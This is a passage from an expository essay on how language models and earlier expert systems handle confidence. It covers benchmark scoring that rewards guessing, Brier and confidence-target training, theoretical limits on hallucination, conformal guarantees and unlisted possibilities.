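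*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) reports that a buzzing threshold below 50% worked better early in the game in later simulations, because a player who stays silent gives the others a better chance to score. But 50% may have been prudent, because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and many of its wrong answers gave away the right one to its opponents. Near the end, if Watson had a lead that only a wrong answer could put at risk, it did not buzz, however confident it was.

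Human champions are selective too. A typical winner answered 47% of the clues and got 90% of those right, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), an American research organisation.

### Why a guess pays on most tests

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as an error, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, compared with zero for a refusal.

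Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the testers choose. The average value of an answer with a probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is above t. If t is 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points, and the guess at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points.

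*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations survive post-training because developers optimize models for tests that reward guessing. Consider two models that each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under ordinary scoring, which doesn't penalize errors, the guesser wins 70 to 60. If the test deducts 3 points for each error, the guesser's 30 errors reduce its score to −20, while the other model still scores 60.

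The paper surveys ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions may still score "I don't know" below a fair response that contains false details. Language models also grade three of the other nine, so a wrong answer that sounds convincing may occasionally count as right.

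Kalai and colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI, doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because a cautious model would still lose on all the others. They propose changing the established benchmarks so that the instructions state a confidence target and the penalty that goes with it. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on which model happens to suit it, but if it is stated, one model can be the best at every target. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 points for a 75% target, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing pay above 67%.)

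The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these benchmarks, but not that the benchmarks are why models guess. Companies choose their own training rewards and could penalize errors however public tests are scored. Guessing fell sharply between some models of 2025 and 2026, which shows that it can change quickly. Some tests already penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis's net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score stated confidence directly and treat a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, so a model can't look better calibrated by refusing hard questions.

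*TruthRL* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing two training rewards. The model almost stopped refusing to answer when a refusal earned the same −1 as a wrong answer, but it kept refusing some questions when a refusal earned 0. The training method compares several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response is a refusal and another is false, both get −1 under the first reward, so training does not favor the refusal.

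### Telling models the cost of an error

If models guess because their tests didn't penalize wrong answers, they might stop when a prompt announces a penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* on models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

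The researchers then applied the threshold outside the model, replacing an answer with a refusal if the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's average, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten averages were still below zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. The method depends on how accurate the stated confidence is, and Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a calibration error of 50 points.

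A different experiment suggests that confidence does affect whether a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o could abstain but was not told when to. The researchers estimated its confidence from its token probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling. The model abstained more often as its estimated confidence fell, and it abstained half the time when that estimate was 77%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer lost a little over three times as many points as a right answer earned.

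The two results are compatible if a model can have a threshold without being able to adjust it to the stakes. In that case, benchmarks with the proposed change would no longer penalize cautious models, but developers would still have to train models to respond to the stated penalty.

### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that learning to predict text encourages calibration, whereas reinforcement learning may favour other goals.

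Training on human preferences has had mixed effects. It has reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. They also cite a 2023 finding that preference-trained models often state confidence levels better calibrated than their token probabilities. So training that makes token probabilities less accurate may not harm stated confidence as much.

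Reasoning models usually also go through training that rewards only correct final answers. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require facts from two passages, after removing one or both passages from two thirds of the examples. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and calibration error fell from 53 points to 37. On six other sets of questions, however, calibration error rose from 40 points to 46.

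Even on the first set, the calibration error fell only because the model was right more often. Its accuracy of 63% and calibration error of 37 points add up to 100, which means that its stated confidence was close to 100% for nearly every answer. The same is true of the other sets, where accuracy was 54% and the error was 46 points. The model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

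### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The Brier penalty alone would not be enough, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%.

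This reward does not discourage guessing, because a model that accurately states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, which is never negative. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, and −0.4 if it states 100%. The model therefore learns to label its guesses with how likely they are to be right, and a user or another program has to decide which ones to discard.

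The table compares this reward with training on correct answers alone. Its second half comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and general questions. For the last row, they first trained the model on evenly spread confidence ratings. The two models answered different questions, so their figures cannot be compared.

| Model | Training | Calibration error, familiar subjects | Calibration error, new subjects |
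|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 53 | 40 |
| | Correct answers only | 37 | 46 |
| | Brier reward | 3 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before further training | 34 | 47 |
| | Correct answers only | 32 | 52 |
| | Brier reward | 14 | 31 |
| | Preliminary stage, then Brier reward | 9 | 18 |

In both experiments, rewarding only correct answers made calibration on new subjects worse. The Brier reward made it much better, though the average error of 18 to 21 points was still large. The Brier reward had little effect on accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B got 62.1% of familiar questions right with it and 63.0% without it, and was slightly more accurate with it on new subjects. On new subjects, the model's confidence levels for contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%, as MYCIN's had for *E. coli* and *Bacteroides*.

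The reward mattered more than having the model write about its uncertainty. The model rewarded only for correct answers had an error of 37 points on familiar questions, which fell to 34 when it analysed its doubts before stating a confidence level. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 3 points, which rose to 9 without that analysis.

Teaching by example can have side effects. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics, and in one version they first showed it 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis. This reduced its calibration error on new subjects from 25 points to 18, but its accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Wang, Luo and colleagues' preliminary stage did not reduce accuracy on new subjects, but on its own it made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones there (discrimination fell from 0.66 to 0.61). Training with the Brier reward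 then raised discrimination to 0.71.

### Training a model to follow a confidence target

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which the prompt states a confidence target and the penalty for errors depends on that target. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model hallucinated about as often whatever the target was.

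He and colleagues traced that failure to a standard step in the training method. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question, four wrong and four refusals. A refusal earns 0, while a wrong answer earns −1 with a target of 50% and −9 with a target of 90%. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which leaves differences of 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. It then divides by the standard deviation, which equals the difference in each case. The refusals end up at +1 and the wrong answers at −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

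They left out the division, but without it the large penalties at high targets could dominate training and make it unstable. They therefore began with the full rewards and gradually scaled them down, most strongly at high targets. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor doesn't change the confidence level above which answering has a higher expected reward than not answering.

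The trained version of Qwen3-4B did respond to the target. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the model's refusals from about 19% to 49% of questions and its accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%. For every 100 questions, that is roughly 55 right and 26 wrong answers at the low target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high one. The user avoids 16 errors but loses 14 right answers, which is worthwhile if an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. On competition mathematics, the first increases from a low target removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones.

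Even so, the 81% average is well below the requested 90%, and results varied widely by subject. The model met every target on school mathematics. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts, fell short by an average of 38 points, even though the targets averaged only 45%. A larger model with 30 billion parameters fell short by 37 points. Under the test's penalties, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

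Training a model to follow a target had mixed results compared with training it to state its confidence and applying a threshold afterwards. The second method, which used a Brier reward, scored slightly higher overall with the 4-billion-parameter model but lower with the 30-billion-parameter model.

### What evaluators of expert systems measured

MYCIN's blind evaluation did not test its certainty factors, but it did not distort them either, because no program was adjusting the rules to raise the judges' ratings. A language model can be trained to raise the same score used to evaluate it, so a score that ignores confidence can change the model's behavior, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B.

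Pathfinder's evaluation was unusual in covering both the probability of each diagnosis and the harm of getting it wrong. Nathwani judged how bad each misdiagnosis would be, which supplied the kind of figures that Chow's rule needs. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. One expert could rate the harms for Pathfinder because the system had a single purpose. A chatbot may get the same question about a drug dose from a student revising for an exam or from a nurse about to give an injection, and no single threshold suits both.

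## Which limits better engineering cannot remove

Developers can change how they reward guessing, but some limits hold for any program, however well they train it. Mathematicians and statisticians have proved several of these limits, always under assumptions, and developers can avoid most of them by giving up something else.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts text well must invent certain facts. They call these facts arbitrary because nobody can work them out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday.

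The proof relies on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 posts about lunches, and 500 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. If you set aside one post at random, there is a 50% chance that its lunch is missing from the other 999. The next post somebody writes is much like the one you set aside, so it also has about a 50% chance of describing a lunch that the training text doesn't mention.

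A model that imitates these posts faithfully must therefore describe new lunches about half the time. It can't tell which of them really happened, and the possible false lunches vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all its new lunches will be false, which gives the bound:

rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration

The full formula also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones, and a second term that is about 0.0002 for a billion documents.

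A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same frequency, on average. The definition does not involve the confidence a model states. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about lunches is badly miscalibrated by this definition, although it is honest about its ignorance.

Kalai and Vempala assumed error-free training text, an unchanging world and no prompts. Relaxing these assumptions would probably lead to more errors. Their most important assumption was that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This fails when there is a pattern to learn, such as a person eating the same lunch every day, and it fails completely for arithmetic.

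*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to models that answer prompts and can abstain. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model without post-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times. The 2025 version of the paper also proved that some calibrated models have error rates barely above the lower bound, so nobody can raise the bound much.

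The bound does not explain why models invent titles of books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear many times in the training text, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. They suggested that it may lack the capacity to store all the real ones. Better engineering could prevent mistakes such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's crediting Andrej Karpathy with someone else's famous paper.

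In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The share of false statements stayed well below 100% partly because the models also became less calibrated, which the bound allows for.

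They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tried.

A developer can also have the model look the fact up or abstain, but abstaining withholds some right answers too. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each factual question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in smaller models asked about concepts that don't exist. Gemma 3 gave false answers 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7%, but the models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

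### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

A system that never hallucinates is possible, although newspapers and some researchers have concluded from results like these that hallucination can never be eliminated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for any question they can't answer. It never hallucinates if its database is correct, but much like an expert system, it can answer only what somebody prepared it for.

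Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework. If at most 1,000 statements are true and a million remain unseen, any given unseen statement has at least a 99.9% chance of being false. A model that generates anything outside its training text is therefore almost certain to generate falsehoods. But this result assumes that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. A model can also generate something new by correctly adding two numbers it has never seen together. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination even if the model still generates new statements.

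A more sweeping claim comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They list all models of a given type and all possible questions, then choose the right answers so that each one contradicts a model:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

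The right answer to the first question contradicts model 1's answer, the right answer to the second contradicts model 2's, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once. In a variation of the argument, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

Xu and colleagues prove that for any model there is some possible set of truths that the model would get wrong. The proof is valid, but it defines the right answers as whatever makes the models wrong. They conclude that real models must also hallucinate about the real world, which doesn't follow, because nobody has shown that the questions people ask have answers of this kind. They make exceptions for models that can consult outside knowledge and models that never answer.

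Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but point out that infinitely many errors can still be rare. For example, a model might fail on every question longer than 10,000 words and on no others. It would fail on infinitely many possible questions, but if only one question in a million were that long, its error rate would be one in a million. They prove that enough good training data can make the error rate as small as anyone wants. But the proof assumes no pattern connecting questions with answers, so the data would have to cover nearly every question that users ask.

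One such limit remains even when a program is allowed to abstain. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that must always stop and output "yes", "no" or "abstain". In any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, the axioms prove some statements, disprove others and leave the rest open. No such program can answer "yes" to everything the theory proves and "no" to everything it disproves, even if any of the three answers is allowed for the open statements.

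A program can search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time. It will eventually find one if either exists, but if neither does, the search never ends. The programmer therefore has to set a cutoff, and any cutoff that a program can calculate will sometimes stop a search that would have succeeded. Simpler theories avoid this problem. For example, a known procedure settles every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

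Imamura's result rules out a program that answers every question with a provable answer and never makes a mistake. It applies to expert systems as much as to language models, but gives no estimate of how often either will be wrong in practice.

### Forecasting an unrestricted future

In a 1982 paper on calibration, the statistician Philip Dawid considered a weather forecaster who has to give a probability of rain every day. He proved that forecasters who use Bayes' theorem and learn each day whether it rained must be certain, even before seeing any data, that they will be well calibrated in the long run.

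A Bayesian forecaster's forecast is the probability of rain according to the forecaster's prior, given the weather so far. If the weather behaves as the prior assumes, it will rain in the long run on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The forecaster is therefore certain that the forecasts will match the frequency of rain, but this certainty depends on the prior being right. If the weather follows a pattern that the prior rules out, the forecasts can be wrong indefinitely, and the forecaster will have given that possibility zero probability.

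David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule can stay calibrated whatever the weather, and Dawid supplied a very short demonstration. If it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points.

People, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. If a health agency forecasts a severe epidemic, the public may take enough precautions to prevent it.

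Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a solution in 1998. The forecaster chooses partly at random, and the weather may depend on the forecaster's method and past forecasts but not on today's random choice. In a simple version, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. If it has rained too often on the 40% days and too seldom on the 50% days, the forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two forecasts. If it then rains, a 40% forecast makes the record worse and a 50% forecast makes it better, while a dry day does the reverse. With the right weights, the expected gains and losses cancel, and the average error shrinks to roughly the spacing between the allowed forecasts.

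The method can produce well-calibrated forecasts without any knowledge of the weather, so a good calibration record is weak evidence that the forecaster understands anything. The method also requires feedback on the outcome after each forecast, but a chatbot seldom receives feedback on whether its answer was right.

### A good average and a bad answer

Calibration is a property of averages. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of medical questions about children, which make up a tenth of the total, and 94.4% of the others, for 90% overall. If it states 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but a parent who asks about a child gets an answer with only a 50% chance of being right.

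Conformal prediction gives the user a set or range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, provided new cases come from the same population as the test cases. But this guarantee is also an average over all cases. In 2021 Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès, Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani published a study of how far such guarantees can extend to particular kinds of case.

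Earlier research had shown that, when cases vary continuously, a guarantee for every individual case requires ranges too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee of 90% within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% overall. Errors then make up at most 1% of all cases, so even if they all fall within one such group, they affect at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can provide this guarantee with ranges much narrower than those needed for 99% overall.

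A developer can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance and testing each one. In the medical example, that means measuring accuracy on questions about children and stating 50% confidence in those answers. Measuring an accuracy of around 90% to within 3 points takes about 400 questions per group, which is manageable for a few dozen groups. But 20 yes-or-no traits, such as whether the question concerns a child or a rare disease, define more than a million groups. Testing them all would take over 400 million questions with known answers. Developers usually assume instead that similar questions have similar error rates, which is often reasonable, but the stated confidence is then no longer guaranteed to be accurate for each group.

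This limit also applies to models that are not trained on language. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that language models cannot, by construction, have calibrated uncertainty, because they learn how people express confidence and not how often they are right. They recommend models trained directly on numerical records for decisions such as pricing insurance. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and they describe a system of this type already in use. Their claim may be fair for a model trained only to predict text, but training with a Brier reward teaches a model how often it is right. The calibration they want from their alternative is also a conformal-type guarantee, which holds on average, so Barber and colleagues' result applies to it too.

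Their argument about missing data is stronger. If the training text describes an insurer's losses only as "worse than expected", no model, however large, can recover the figures from that description. Giving the model the original records solves this for small tasks, but large records may not fit in its input.

### When the questions change

An average also depends on the mix of cases. If the share of questions about children rises from a tenth to a half, the medical model's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, although the model hasn't changed. Its stated confidence of 90% is then far too high. If its stated confidence had been 50% for questions about children and 94% for the rest, it would have stayed calibrated under any mix.

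Separate accuracy figures for each group don't help if accuracy changes within a group, for example when doctors adopt new guidelines for treating children. De Dombal's program for abdominal pain may have had this problem in new hospitals. No test on old cases can rule out such a change. Developers need either checkable answers from the new conditions or a good reason to think nothing relevant has changed.

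Models vary widely in how much their calibration worsens as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues estimated this effect on LifeEval, the life-expectancy test. When the best achievable chance of being right fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 10 points for Claude Haiku 3, 8 for DeepSeek-V3 and only 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Haiku 3's confidence could therefore match its accuracy at only one level of difficulty, while R1 adjusted its confidence almost completely to the harder questions.

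Testing a model on new subjects is a harder test of its calibration. In experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Wang, Luo and colleagues, training with a Brier reward made models much better calibrated on new subjects than they were before the training, but still much worse than on familiar ones. Engineering can therefore reduce the loss of calibration on new subjects, but it can't guarantee to eliminate it.

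### The possibility that nobody listed

All these results assume that someone has described the possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain. In the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a basis of modern Bayesian decision theory, a decision maker in principle lists every possible state of the world and the result of each action in each state. Savage thought it ridiculous to attempt this for a whole life, and applied the theory to simplified "small worlds".

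In Savage's best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth into it. The small world has two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. It has no state in which the egg smells fresh but carries salmonella. Savage believed that choosing a suitable small world took judgment and experience, and that nobody could give complete rules for doing it.

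Probabilities over an incomplete list can obey every rule and still be badly wrong. Suppose a program considers only two hypotheses about a bent coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 70% of the time, and gives them equal priors. In fact the coin is fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the likelihood ratio is

(0.4/0.7)⁵⁰ × (0.6/0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

The program now assigns a probability of 99.9% to the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and more tosses will usually raise that probability. Like Dawid's Bayesians, it initially assigned probability 1 to its forecasts being calibrated, but it will keep forecasting 40% for a coin that lands heads half the time. Bayes' theorem can't correct this because the true hypothesis had a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability.

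One reply comes from the philosopher Abner Shimony, who proposed in 1970 that scientists should give part of their belief to a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. The catch-all raises the same difficulty as an entry for "other disease", since nobody can say how probable the evidence is under an unstated theory.

When similar cases recur, the Turing and Good method can at least provide an estimate of how much probability to reserve for something new. If a laboratory's last 1,000 biopsies include 20 diseases that each appeared only once, there is about a 2% chance that the next patient has a disease the laboratory hasn't seen. The method doesn't predict what that disease looks like under a microscope, so the laboratory can't use it to identify which patient has it. It also can't be used for a unique event, because there is no sample of similar cases to count.

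In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a rule for revising probabilities once someone has thought of the missing possibility. The rule reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Suppose a pathologist gives mononucleosis a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease 0.1, then realizes that a third disease could be present and gives it 0.2. The other two become 0.72 and 0.08, so their odds are still 9 to 1. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2, and it can't be applied until the pathologist has thought of the third disease.

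Language models have an advantage here because they can suggest diseases that nobody listed for them. A doctor can ask one what else might explain a patient's symptoms, and it may name something the doctor had overlooked. But it can also fail to name the right disease, particularly one that nobody has yet described.
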